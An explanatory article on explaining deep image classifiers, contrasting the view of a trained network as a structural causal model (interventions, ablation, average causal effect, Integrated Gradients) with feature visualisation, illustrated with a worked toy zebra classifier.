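# Explaining deep classifiers by their own causal structure and by feature visualisation

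## Classifiers, causes and what a "why" question asks

A deep image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixels of a picture and outputs a score for each category on a fixed list. Its answer is the category with the highest score. Engineers choose the general form of the calculation, but a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside it, often millions of them, until the scores fit a large set of labelled pictures. Someone with a copy of the trained network can follow every step of the arithmetic and still not know why it classified a particular photograph as a zebra.

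Researchers have tried two ways of finding out. One treats the network as a system of causes and effects. Researchers change something in the picture or inside the network, run the calculation again and see whether the score changes. The other, feature visualisation, produces synthetic images to show what the parts of the network respond to. People call the results of both "explanations", but the methods answer different questions.

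### What the classifier computes

The simplest image classifier, a linear classifier, has no depth. *Image Classification with CNNs*, a set of Stanford lecture slides by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025), uses the example of a colour picture 32 pixels high and 32 wide. With three colour values per pixel, the picture consists of 3,072 numbers. For each category, the classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. Ten categories therefore need ten rows of 3,072 weights. Each row acts as a template for its category. A single template represents zebras poorly because they may face left or right, or stand half hidden behind another zebra.

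A deep network has layers between the pixels and the scores. Each layer computes new numbers from those in the layer before. In a convolutional network, many layers do this with filters. A filter is a small block of weights, say five pixels by five and three colours deep. The network lays the filter over one patch of the picture, multiplies each of its 75 weights by the value underneath, adds up the products and a bias, and records the result. Then it shifts the filter by one pixel and repeats the calculation. A five-by-five filter fits into a 32-by-32 picture in 28 × 28 positions, so it produces a 28-by-28 grid of numbers, called its activation map. Six filters produce six maps, and each filter in the next convolutional layer extends through all six.

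A channel is the map produced by one filter. Each number in the map is the activation of one neuron, which is the filter applied at one position. A unit is a single neuron or a whole channel, and its activation is a number computed from the input. For a channel, that number has to be a summary of the map, such as its average.

The network then applies a simple function, the ReLU (rectified linear unit), to each weighted sum: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without a step like this, adding layers would achieve nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum. The ReLU also matters for studying causes, because small changes to z have no effect downstream while z is below zero.

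Pooling layers shrink the maps along the way. At the end, one or more fully connected layers compute the class scores, with every neuron using all the numbers from the previous layer. Course notes from Stanford distinguish layers with trained weights (convolutional and fully connected) from those that apply a fixed function (ReLU and pooling). AlexNet, the 2012 network that made this design famous, has 60 million weights and biases and about 650,000 neurons, and it sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. People can make some sense of its first-layer filters by eye, since many are edges at various angles or pairs of opposing colours. Deeper layers are harder to visualise, and Li and colleagues describe them in their slides as tending towards larger structures such as eyes and letters. They also write that convolutional networks dominated computer vision from roughly 2012 to 2020, and that another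 architecture, the transformer, took over from 2021.

Many classifiers end with a softmax, which converts the class scores into probabilities that sum to one. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, treats the raw score (or logit) as the evidence for a class and the probability as the likelihood of the class given that evidence. An explanation has to specify whether it is about the score or the probability, because the probability of "zebra" can rise when the score for "horse" falls, even if the zebra score does not change.

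### Seeing, doing and looking back

The causal approach borrows its language from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its basic object is the structural causal model, or SCM. In the definition that Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, use, an SCM has four ingredients:

- a finite set of variables X that the model accounts for (the endogenous variables);
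- a set of outside variables U that it leaves unexplained (the exogenous ones);
- for each variable in X, a function that computes its value from its direct causes and, where needed, an outside variable;
- a probability distribution over U.

All the randomness comes from the outside variables, U. Once they have values, the functions determine every endogenous variable. A drawing of the model has a dot for each endogenous variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect.

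In wildlife photographs, an outside variable, the photographer's location, influences both whether there is dry grass in the background and whether there is a zebra in the frame. Grass and zebras therefore tend to appear together, though neither causes the other. Seeing grass in a photograph gives someone reason to expect a zebra, even though planting grass would not produce one.

The do-operator captures that difference. The operation do(X = x) replaces the function that normally gives X its value with the constant x and leaves every other function alone. Everything downstream of X is then recomputed. *Causal Learning for Socially Responsible AI* (Cheng, Mosallanezhad and colleagues, 2021) describes the same operation on the causal graph as removing all the arrows that lead into X. P(y | x) is the probability of y among cases where X turned out to be x, while P(y | do(x)) is the probability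 of y when somebody forces X to be x. In the photographs, P(zebra | grass) can be high even though forcing grass to be present has no effect on whether there are zebras.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues treat a trained network as an SCM of this kind, with its neurons as the variables and its own formulas as the functions. An intervention then means overwriting a pixel or an activation and letting the rest of the calculation run. They study how an input influences a function that training has already fixed, not the causal relations in the world the pictures came from.

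*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sorts causal questions into three levels, and a classifier provides an example of each.

*Association*, written P(y | x), describes which things occur together. For example, we might ask whether, among ten thousand test photographs, those with dry grass get higher zebra scores than those without. To answer this, we only need to run the classifier on the unaltered photographs and compare the scores.

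*Intervention* concerns what happens to y when somebody sets x, written P(y | do(x)). For example, how would the average zebra score change if an experimenter painted over the grass in all of those photographs? To find out, the experimenter has to alter the pictures and run them through the classifier again.

*Counterfactual* questions are about a case that has already happened. For example, if a classifier labelled a photograph with grass in it "zebra", would it have done so without the grass? Pearl writes such questions as P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that the outcome would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and the outcome was y′. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) says that interventional questions typically concern the future, while counterfactual questions concern the past.

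Evidence from a lower level does not in general answer a question from a higher one. Pearl's example is a shop that wants to know what would happen if it doubled a price. It cannot learn this from past sales figures, because earlier price rises took place in other circumstances. The equivalent mistake with a network is to conclude that a channel produces the zebra score because its activation predicts the score very well. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes the same mistake for language models that refuse a request. An internal activation can predict refusal accurately while something in an earlier layer causes both the activation and the refusal.

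The step from intervention to counterfactual is usually harder still. A drug trial shows how patients fare on average with and without the drug, but it can't show how a particular patient who took the drug would have fared without it. The standard remedy has three stages, which *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) lists as abduction, action and prediction. Abduction works out from what happened what the outside conditions must have been, action makes the change, and prediction computes the new outcome under those same conditions. This is unusually easy for a trained classifier, because the outside condition is the picture, which the experimenter already has and can run as often as needed. Few systems are as fully specified as a trained network, and *The Causal-Neural Connection* (2021) notes that a fully specified SCM fixes the answers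 at all three levels.

Joshi and colleagues are more guarded, and hold that counterfactual claims about the insides of language models remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. They accept that editing the activations can show what would have happened on one particular run. The difficulty is more in interpreting the edit. Recomputing shows that the score would have dropped if these 40 numbers had been zero, but the claim "without the stripes, the model would not have classified the image as a zebra" also requires evidence that the 40 numbers represented stripes.

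We also cannot learn from the network alone how it would have classified an animal had that animal been born without stripes. The answer depends on how the photograph would have looked, and the network contains no model of how photographs come about. Pearl places deep learning at the level of association for a related reason: we cannot answer questions about actions in the world using a system that only fits observed data. This limits what we can learn about zebras from a network, but the network is itself a mechanism, and people can intervene on it freely.

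### Four things "why did it say zebra?" can mean

Pearl classes "why?" questions as counterfactual, as does *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning*, a survey by Moraffah, Karami and colleagues (2020). The philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account likewise treats causal claims as claims about what happens under interventions. On these views, a "why" question asks what would happen if something were different. They leave open what the questioner wants to vary, and with a classifier there are at least four candidates.

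Someone who asks "why" may want to know which properties of the input picture changed the score. "Because of the stripes" would answer that question. Chattopadhyay and colleagues address a version of it when they ask what causal effect one input neuron has on one output neuron. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes an older and cruder technique called occlusion, in which one covers part of the picture with a grey square and records how far the prediction moves.

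An engineer who wants to repair the network is more likely to ask which internal parts carried the effect from the picture to the score. The example in Moraffah and colleagues is the impact of the n-th filter of the m-th layer on the predictions. The usual experiment is ablation, which removes a unit's contribution, normally by setting its activation to zero or to its mean, while the picture and the weights stay as they were. (Moraffah and colleagues use the word for removing a component and then retraining the network. That is a much more expensive experiment, and a different one, since a retrained network may make up for the loss.)

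Suppose the answer is channel 42. This will not satisfy many people, because they do not know what channel 42 responds to, and switching it off will not tell them. Feature visualisation is meant to show what a unit responds to. *Feature Visualization* separates this method from attribution, which studies "what part of an example is responsible" for the network's activation on that example. To visualise a unit, a researcher starts from noise and changes the image step by step until the unit's activation is high. This does not require the photograph that prompted the original question.

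One can also ask why training produced a network with such a channel. The direct way to test a training picture's effect is to delete it, retrain the network from scratch and compare the two scores for the photograph. Doing this for every picture would require one training run per picture, so researchers often use influence functions, which estimate the effect of a deletion from the trained network's derivatives, without retraining. The choice of architecture and the training settings also helped shape the network.

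The causal approach addresses the input and the internal parts, while feature visualisation addresses what the parts respond to. Both take the finished network as given, so neither addresses training. Zhang and colleagues divide attribution methods by whether they assign credit to input features, internal components or training data, and argue that all of them rely on much the same techniques. Their scheme reasonably leaves out what a component responds to, because feature visualisation does not assign credit.

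Answering one of these questions can leave the others unanswered. An experimenter can establish that covering the stripes lowers the zebra score without knowing which channels were involved, and a researcher can produce a striped image for a channel that has no influence on the zebra score. Each question can also be asked at any of Pearl's levels. For channel 42, one may ask whether its activation rises and falls with the zebra score, whether switching it off lowers the score on average, or whether a particular photograph would have kept its label without it.

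### A classifier small enough to check by hand

Real networks are too large for anyone to know the right explanation in advance, which makes it difficult to tell when a method has gone wrong. A toy case helps. The two-feature classifier has two inputs, x1 for stripes and x2 for a mane, each a number between 0 (absent) and 1 (fully present). It has two hidden units, meaning units that lie between input and output, and one zebra score y:

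h1 = ReLU(x1)

h2 = ReLU(x2)

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − h1 − h2)

Half the animals in its training data have both features and half have neither, so the inputs x1 and x2 are always equal in training. The formula still gives a score for every combination, including the two that never occurred.

| Stripes (x1) | Mane (x2) | Zebra score (y) | Share of training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | half |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | none |
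| 0 | 1 | 1 | none |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | half |

Either feature is enough for a full score, and having both adds nothing. The example is simplified in that its inputs are already "stripes" and "mane", whereas a real classifier receives pixels and somebody has to work out which of them amount to a stripe. It does keep one difficulty of real data, which is that the two features occur together in the training cases. A person who saw only those cases and their scores could not tell this classifier from one that depends on stripes alone, or on the mane alone. The two middle rows of the table would show the difference, but getting them requires changing one feature while leaving the other as it was.

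## The claim that a network's architecture is a causal model

Recomputing a network's output after a change answers a causal question only if the network really is an SCM. Chattopadhyay and colleagues argue for this in a short proposition about feedforward networks, in which every connection runs from one layer to the layer above it. Their Proposition 1 states that a feedforward network with layers l1, l2, …, ln has a corresponding SCM:

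M([l1, l2, …, ln], U, [f1, f2, …, fn], P_U)

The neurons in all the layers are the endogenous variables. Each fi is the set of functions that compute layer i, U contains the outside variables that determine the input, and P_U is their distribution. The proof is short. By design, every neuron after the input layer is a function of the neurons in the previous layer, and every input neuron can be treated as a function of some outside variable, which is all that the definition of an SCM requires. Chattopadhyay and colleagues themselves call the interpretation trivial.

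The proof gives each input neuron its own independent outside variable, which does not suit the two-feature classifier. Stripes and mane always occur together in its training data, so a single outside variable has to set both x1 and x2 to 0 half the time and to 1 the other half. Elsewhere in the paper, Chattopadhyay and colleagues let several inputs share an outside cause, which allows for this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) defines the SCM as the network together with a distribution of inputs, so the same weights with a different collection of photographs make a different SCM. This can change averages over the photographs, but not answers about a single photograph.

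### Removing the hidden layers

Corollary 1.1 states that this SCM can shrink to one that contains only the input and output layers. The method is substitution. Starting from the output, one replaces each hidden neuron with the formula that computes it, and continues backwards until only inputs remain. For the two-feature classifier this takes one round:

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − h1 − h2)

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x2))

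The inputs are never negative, so ReLU(x1) equals x1 and ReLU(x2) equals x2. The formula then simplifies to y = min(1, x1 + x2). In the drawing, the paths x1 → h1 → y and x2 → h2 → y become the single arrows x1 → y and x2 → y.

The reduced model correctly predicts the effect of any change to the inputs. It cannot predict what would happen if h1 were set to zero, because it no longer contains h1. Chattopadhyay and colleagues justify the reduction by noting that, in practice, the training data supply values only for the input and output layers. But anyone who has the network can also read its hidden activations. The reduction suits their own question, the average causal effect of an input on an output, but would not help an engineer find which filter to repair.

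### Networks with loops

A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and feeds some of its activations back into itself, so its graph has a loop when drawn directly. Chattopadhyay and colleagues warn that an SCM with loops may fail to determine a unique distribution over its variables. For example, if a single neuron has the equation h = ReLU(h + x), every non-negative value of h satisfies it when x is 0, and no value does when x is 1.

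The remedy is to unfold the network in time, giving each neuron a separate copy for each step. At step t, the equation becomes h_t = ReLU(h_(t−1) + x_t). If h_0 = 0 and the inputs are 1 and then 0, the neuron's value is unambiguously 1 at both steps. All the arrows now run forwards in time, so Proposition 1 applies.

Removing the hidden neurons takes more care in a recurrent network. An input at one step can influence outputs at later steps, so the reduced graph needs arrows for those influences too. Unlike ordinary image classifiers, some recurrent networks also use each output as the next input, for instance when they predict an aircraft's trajectory. Changing an early input then changes later ones, which breaks the assumption that inputs do not cause one another. Chattopadhyay and colleagues handle this by running the network forward from the changed value and using the later inputs that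 result.

### From the wiring to the conclusion

The full argument for studying a network this way has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The computation graph is directed and acyclic.
2. The experimenter knows every function in it.
3. The experimenter can set any node by hand and leave all the other functions as they were.
4. Causal questions about the network therefore need no causal discovery.

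Causal discovery means working out from data which variables cause which. It is hard because, as *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) notes, some causal model always underlies an observed distribution, but the distribution does not determine which one. If stripes and manes always appear together, stripes might cause manes, manes might cause stripes, or something else might cause both. Chattopadhyay and colleagues do not need causal discovery because they start from a function that training has already fixed.

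The graph has no loops because the network is feedforward, and its functions are in the file that stores the weights. The ability to set nodes by hand deserves more attention than it usually gets, because interventions outside a computer rarely affect only their target. A drug meant to block one enzyme, for example, may affect three others. Overwriting an activation changes what later layers receive but leaves the weights unchanged, as the do-operator requires.

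Searching for the arrows of the causal graph would be wasted effort. Bleher (2026) points out in *The Tangled Web They Weave* that intervening on individual neurons to find causal links would only reproduce the architecture. The open questions are how much a given change matters and for which pictures.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), a study of a language model with 7 billion parameters, describes working with such a network as almost the reverse of most real-world causal analysis. The researchers know the causal model "with complete certainty", can carry out long chains of interventions quickly, and can read every variable at once. A biologist studying a cell has none of these advantages. The drawback is that the network's variables, like channel 42, have no obvious meaning.

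The most useful advantage may be that an experiment on a network can be rerun exactly, which is impossible with a single patient in a drug trial. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) uses a small feedforward network to explain why exact reruns are possible. Fixing the input and the intervention also fixes all the activations and the output, so randomness enters only through the choice of inputs and interventions.

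McGrath and colleagues can therefore define an effect for a single case. The total effect of changing a variable Z from z to z′ on an output Y, in a context u, is

TE = Y(u | do(Z = z′)) − Y(u | do(Z = z))

For an image classifier, u is the picture. If the two-feature classifier receives a picture with stripes and no mane, changing h1 from 1 to 0 has a total effect of −1 on the score. If the picture has both stripes and a mane, the same change has a total effect of 0. An experimenter can measure each effect exactly by running the classifier twice, without a control group, and needs a sample only to make claims about photographs in general.

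Some networks, such as diffusion models, draw random numbers as they run. McGrath and colleagues would add an outside variable for each source of noise. An experimenter who saves the random numbers can then replay the run. (Some hardware also introduces tiny rounding differences between runs, which seldom matter at the scale of a class score.)

### Every program has a graph like this

A sceptic could reply that the claim applies to too many things to be interesting. Tax calculators and spreadsheets also have inputs, intermediate values and outputs. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) represents any algorithm for a task as a deterministic causal model. Corollary 1.1 strengthens the objection, since it reduces any feedforward network, however complicated, to a graph with arrows from inputs to outputs and no nodes in between. Even an untrained network with random weights satisfies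 Proposition 1.

Bleher's experiments show that this is a practical worry. They used small networks that sort points in a plane into its four quadrants. For each network and quadrant, Bleher catalogued which groups of neurons, when suppressed together, shift the activation of another neuron. The catalogues had at most 23 entries for networks with hand-set weights and up to 365 for trained networks. This difference is not good evidence that training created a rich causal structure, because untrained networks with random weights gave catalogues of comparable size. For one of the two architectures, five of the twelve untrained catalogues were larger than the trained network's catalogue for the same quadrant.

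The objection is correct about the graph, and an SCM with 650,000 neurons does not yet explain anything. Proposition 1 is useful even though it does not explain the zebra label, because it guarantees that overwriting a value and recomputing gives a true answer to a causal question about the network. It is good that this guarantee is easy to obtain. The results of the interventions do not follow from the proposition, so one has to run the network to learn that covering the stripes halves a photograph's zebra score.

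*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sensibly suggests applying the same analysis to a randomised copy of the network as a safeguard. If the copy yields an equally impressive explanation, that explanation is not evidence of anything the network learned. (The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people, and found "significant" activity because they had not corrected for running many tests.) The paper also warns that several explanations can still fit even with full access to the network and unlimited interventions. This problem, called identifiability, arises once people try to summarise the network in fewer variables.

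### Same outputs, different causes inside

Two networks can also give identical outputs for different internal reasons. Here is a rewired version of the two-feature classifier:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − h2

The first hidden unit adds up the features, and the second computes the excess over one, which the output subtracts. Substitution gives y = min(1, x1 + x2), exactly as before. No test that uses only inputs and outputs could tell the two networks apart. Interventions on the hidden units can, as the scores for a picture with both stripes and a mane show:

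| Intervention | Score, original network | Score, rewired network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| do(x1 = 0) | 1 | 1 |
| do(h1 = 0) | 1 | −1 |
| do(h2 = 0) | 1 | 2 |

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, built a larger demonstration. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They devised six procedures for it, four that sort the list and two that count to detect duplicates. They wrote each procedure into a transformer by hand and generated 100 variants of each. All 600 networks scored above 96%. They then compared the networks' internal activations on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. Similarity averaged 0.43 among the four sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting procedures.

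This is a serious problem for anyone who infers a mechanism from behaviour. It is only a minor problem for the causal reading, which assigns an SCM to each network rather than to the function the network computes. Networks that work differently should have different SCMs, as these do.

The example does limit what the reduced SCM can establish. Both networks have the same reduced SCM, so any method based on it must treat them alike. Chattopadhyay and colleagues consider this a strength of their method, since an input's effect should not depend on how someone implemented the function. That seems right for questions about inputs. But two networks with the same reduced SCM can differ internally, so the attributions cannot show which internal parts carried the effect, and a finding about the parts of one zebra classifier may not hold for another with the same accuracy.

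### Causes in the model and causes in the world

The remaining objection is that the graph covers only the model, not the world in the photographs. Proponents of the causal approach agree, and McGrath and colleagues explicitly decline to claim that networks form causal models of their training data.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, keep the two apart by giving every feature two variables, one for the true feature of an object in the world and one for the input given to the algorithm. Normally the true feature determines the input. Intervening on the input cuts that connection without changing the object, as when someone edits the stripes out of a photograph of a zebra.

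Janzing and colleagues use the same data as the two-feature classifier but a simpler function, f(x1, x2) = x1, which does not depend on x2. Observing that x2 is 1 still raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1, because x1 must then be 1 as well. But if someone sets x2 to 1 and draws x1 from its usual distribution, the expected output stays at 1/2. They argue that the second calculation is the right one for explaining the algorithm, and that it requires no knowledge of what causes what outside the computer.

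Moraffah and colleagues report Pearl's view that explanation requires a causal model of the environment. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) puts this into practice by placing an SCM of the world in front of the network. In one example, a bank's network uses five yes-or-no facts to predict whether loan applicants will default. In the SCM of the applicant, high income can cause high expenses, so changing "high income" to "no" also changes "high expenses" to "no", and the network receives both changes. Editing income directly in the network's input would leave expenses unchanged.

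Whether an explanation accounts for dependencies between inputs affects the results. Strobel and colleagues looked for minimal sets of facts that, if altered, would change the prediction, holding some other facts at their actual values if necessary. In a case study of the US food assistance programme, ignoring the dependencies more than doubled the median number of causes they reported, and 14.9% of those causes were spurious according to their SCM of the applicants, which they assume to be correct.

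An applicant who asks what in their circumstances led to a refusal needs a model of the world, but an auditor who asks whether the network responds to the income field does not. The two models are also compatible, since the outputs of the world model are the inputs of the network, and adding the world model does not change the network's SCM. The objection therefore shows that Proposition 1 cannot answer the applicant's question, but it gives no reason to doubt the answers the proposition does support.

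For photographs, a model of the world would have to compute pixels from the animal, the light and the camera, which is far harder to write down than a model of five facts about an applicant. But pixels have one advantage, which Chattopadhyay and colleagues observe: someone can paint over part of a picture without changing the neighbouring pixels. Pixels resemble their neighbours because they share causes in the scene, so the experimenter can change one without having to work out effects on the others.

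### What each kind of evidence supports

Even when the SCM is beyond dispute, people can claim more than their experiments establish. Joshi and colleagues list what each level of Pearl's hierarchy entitles a researcher to say about a model. Applied to channel 42 of a zebra classifier, their scheme looks like this:

| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Channel 42's activation predicts the zebra label | The label is decodable from channel 42 | The network uses channel 42 to recognise zebras |
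| Overwriting channel 42 changes the average score on a set of photographs | Changing channel 42 affects the score under the tested conditions | Channel 42 is the zebra mechanism |
| Overwriting channel 42 in one particular run changes the label | This change would have altered the label of this photograph | The same holds for other photographs |

They pay particular attention to the difference between a unit being sufficient and being necessary. In the original two-feature classifier, h1 is sufficient, because setting it to 1 on a picture with neither feature raises the score from 0 to 1. It is not necessary, because the score stays at 1 when h1 is set to 0 on a picture with both features. A researcher who ran only the first experiment might well call h1 "the zebra unit" and miss that the score can be 1 without it.

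Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers to see how often claims are worded more strongly than the evidence supports. For roughly half the claims, the wording allowed a stronger reading than the method justified. This figure is only a rough indication, because language models did the annotation under human oversight and the result depends heavily on how one reads verbs such as "encodes".

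### Whether anyone can check a counterfactual

Joshi and colleagues argue that counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable, because overwriting an activation performs only the action step of a counterfactual and doesn't provide the structural model that abduction and prediction need. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that a network can be rerun exactly.

For a deterministic classifier, Proposition 1 supplies what they say is missing, because the network itself is the structural model. Their own test of whether a component was necessary compares two runs on the same input, one of them with the component set to zero. Their verdict is therefore too strong for claims about what a deterministic network would have computed if a particular activation had been different. They are writing about language models, which often choose words at random, but saving the random numbers and reusing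 them in the second run allows the same comparison.

Critics of treating a network's architecture as a causal model have a better case when the causal claim is about a concept, such as "stripes". Researchers know every function that connects the activations, but they don't know which activations correspond to stripes, so they know only part of the causal model they need. *Amortized Counterfactual Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a causal question may have no unique answer in that situation.

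Even for plain activations, "if h1 had been zero" can mean two things. The same paper distinguishes interventionist counterfactuals, which override one of the model's equations, from backtracking counterfactuals, which keep all the equations and ask what different outside conditions would have produced the new value. In the rewired network, with stripes and mane both present, forcing h1 to zero leaves h2 at 1 and gives a score of −1. No picture could produce that combination of activations. For this reason, Bleher objects to setting activations to zero and instead changes the input so that the chosen neurons' activations gradually fall to zero. In the rewired network, h1 can reach zero this way only if both features disappear, which also brings h2 to zero and gives a score of 0.

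Both scores are exact, and anyone with the network can check them. An engineer who plans to delete h1 needs the −1, while someone who wants to know how the network would have scored a picture that did not activate h1 needs the 0.

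## The causal effect of an input on the output

Rerunning a classifier on a changed picture gives the exact effect of that change, but the same change can have a different effect on another picture. To get a single figure for each value of an input, Chattopadhyay and colleagues average over pictures and call the result the average causal effect (ACE).

### Averaging over the other inputs

The first quantity needed is the interventional expectation, E[y | do(x_i = α)], which is the average output when input x_i is set to α and the other inputs vary as they do in the data. The direct way to calculate it is to replace x_i with α in every training example, run the network and average the outputs.

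Suppose an experimenter sets the stripes in the two-feature classifier to some value a between 0 and 1. Half the training examples have no mane, and their score becomes a. The other half have a mane, which is enough for a score of 1 whatever happens to the stripes. The average is

E[y | do(x1 = a)] = ½ · a + ½ · 1 = (1 + a)/2

An effect also needs something to compare with. For an input that is either on or off, researchers usually subtract the "off" average from the "on" average. Here that gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Most network inputs take a continuous range of values and have no natural "off", so Chattopadhyay and colleagues subtract a baseline instead:

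ACE(x_i = α) = E[y | do(x_i = α)] − baseline

The baseline is the average of the interventional expectation over all the values the experimenter might have chosen. Without better information, the experimenter treats every value in the input's range as equally likely. For stripes, (1 + a)/2 rises linearly from 0.5 to 1, so the baseline is 0.75. The ACE is therefore +0.25 at a = 1 and −0.25 at a = 0. The mane has the same effects, because the formula is symmetric in the two features.

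They prefer this baseline to a fixed reference, such as an all-black image, because adding the same constant to every input can change attributions relative to a fixed reference. The averaged baseline moves with the inputs, but it depends on their range. If stripes could run from 0 to 2, the baseline would be 0.875 and the effect of a = 1 would halve, although the classifier would be the same.

Forcing stripes from 0 to 1 changes the mean score by 0.5, but comparing training examples with and without stripes gives a difference of 1. Animals with stripes in the data always also have a mane, so the observed difference includes the mane's contribution.

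The averaging also loses information. For a classifier that requires both features, y = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), the interventional expectation is a/2 and the baseline is 0.25, so the effects are again +0.25 and −0.25. The ACE therefore cannot distinguish a classifier that needs both features from one for which either is enough. It can also miss an influence entirely. If y = |x1 − x2|, adding stripes raises the score by 1 when there is no mane and lowers it by 1 when there is one. These changes cancel out, so the ACE of stripes is zero at every value.

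### A shortcut through the average input

Averaging directly requires running the network once on every training example for each value of α. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also worry that the estimate would be noisy when there are many inputs. They replace direct averaging with an approximation that needs only the means and covariances of the inputs, which they calculate once from the training data.

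Let μ be the average input under the intervention. Its i-th entry is α, and the other entries are the ordinary training means. Near μ, a second-order Taylor expansion approximates the network's function f by its value, its slopes and its curvature at that point:

f(x) ≈ f(μ) + ∇f(μ)ᵀ(x − μ) + ½ (x − μ)ᵀ ∇²f(μ) (x − μ)

Here ∇f(μ) is the list of slopes, one per input, and ∇²f(μ) is the table of second derivatives, known as the Hessian. Now average both sides over the data. The deviations x − μ average to zero, so the slope term disappears, and what remains is

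E[y | do(x_i = α)] ≈ f(μ) + ½ Tr(∇²f(μ) · Cov)

Cov is the table of covariances between the inputs, and Tr sums the diagonal entries of the product. The row and column of Cov for x_i are zero because x_i no longer varies.

The Hessian has an entry for every pair of inputs, so computing it is slow when there are many. But the formula needs only the Hessian's product with the covariances, which can be estimated by running the network at μ and at points slightly to either side. On a network with four hidden layers for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, this cut the time per calculation from 3.04 seconds to 0.04.

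The expansion assumes a smooth function, as Chattopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge, but ReLU networks are piecewise linear, with kinks where the pieces meet. The two-feature classifier shows how much this can matter. At a = 0.6, the average input has 0.6 of stripes and 0.5 of mane. Its score is min(1, 1.1) = 1, and the curvature correction is zero because the function is flat there, whereas the exact average score is (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8. Across the whole range of a, the approximation raises the baseline from 0.75 to 0.875 and changes the two effects from +0.25 and −0.25 to +0.125 and −0.375.

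Photograph classifiers pose a further problem because the average input is the pixel-by-pixel average of the training set, which is a blur. The formula uses the classifier's score, slopes and curvature at this blur to approximate its behaviour on thousands of real pictures.

Finally, Chattopadhyay and colleagues calculate the interventional expectation at several evenly spaced values of α and fit a polynomial to the results, using a Bayesian criterion to choose its degree. They call this polynomial a causal regressor. They integrate it to get the baseline and can then evaluate it to find the effect of any new value without calculating the Hessian again. With exact values for the stripes, the regressor would be the line 0.5 + 0.5a. The regressor also shows how the average output changes across an input's whole range, which is useful for questions about the classifier in general.

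### The argument against Integrated Gradients

Chattopadhyay and colleagues compare the ACE with Integrated Gradients, a widely used method that explains one output relative to a reference input x′. Janzing and colleagues give its definition:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂x_i dt

The attribution of x_i is the average slope of f with respect to x_i along the straight line from the reference to the actual input, multiplied by the total change in x_i. The attributions of all the inputs add up to f(x) − f(x′).

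Chattopadhyay and colleagues base their case against Integrated Gradients on the function f(a, b) = ab with the reference (2, 2). For the input (3, 5), Integrated Gradients attributes about 3.5 to a and 7.5 to b. For (3, 100), it attributes about 51 to a and 245 to b. They call this misleading because a has the same value and the same reference in both cases, so the entire change in the output comes from b.

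That is true of the change from (3, 5) to (3, 100), but Integrated Gradients compares each input with (2, 2). Raising a from 2 to 3 adds 2 to the product when b is 2, 5 when b is 5, and 100 when b is 100. The attribution to a is 3.5 for the first input, halfway between 2 and 5, and 51 for the second, halfway between 2 and 100. In a product, the effect of a depends on b, so an explanation of a single case has good reason to reflect this.

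The ACE of a = 3 is the distance of 3 from the midpoint of a's range, multiplied by the mean of b. It is the same for both inputs because it does not use their values of b. This helps when describing the function in general but is a drawback when explaining why one particular output was 300. The example therefore shows that the two methods measure different things, and it is weak evidence that Integrated Gradients is biased.

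The difference matters for a picture with both stripes and a mane. Relative to a picture with neither, Integrated Gradients attributes 0.5 to each feature, which accounts for the whole score of 1. The ACE of each is +0.25. Removing either one alone leaves the score at 1, so each has an individual effect of zero. All three values are calculated correctly, so anyone who reports one of them as "the importance of stripes" should say which comparison it comes from.

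### Early results on small networks

The 2019 experiments were small, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues left convolutional networks for future work. In the first experiment, they trained a three-layer ReLU network on the Iris data set, which contains four measurements of flowers from three species, and plotted the causal regressors. Small petals raised the score for setosa, medium ones the score for versicolor and large ones the score for virginica. A decision tree trained on the same data split the species by petal width at similar values. This makes the curves plausible, but the tree only shows what separates the species in the data, so it can't confirm which measurements the network relies on.

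A synthetic test came closer to checking the network itself. Each sequence had 10 to 15 numbers. The first three clustered around 1 in one class and around −1 in the other, and the rest were noise around 0. A recurrent network with a single hidden neuron learned to separate the classes with 98.94% accuracy. Integrated Gradients gave positive attributions to all three informative numbers, while the causal method gave positive attributions to the first two and zero to the third.

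Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested which was right by replacing one number at a time with noise in a million test sequences. Replacing the first number changed 1,956 predictions, the second 9, and the third none. They concluded that the network did not use the third number.

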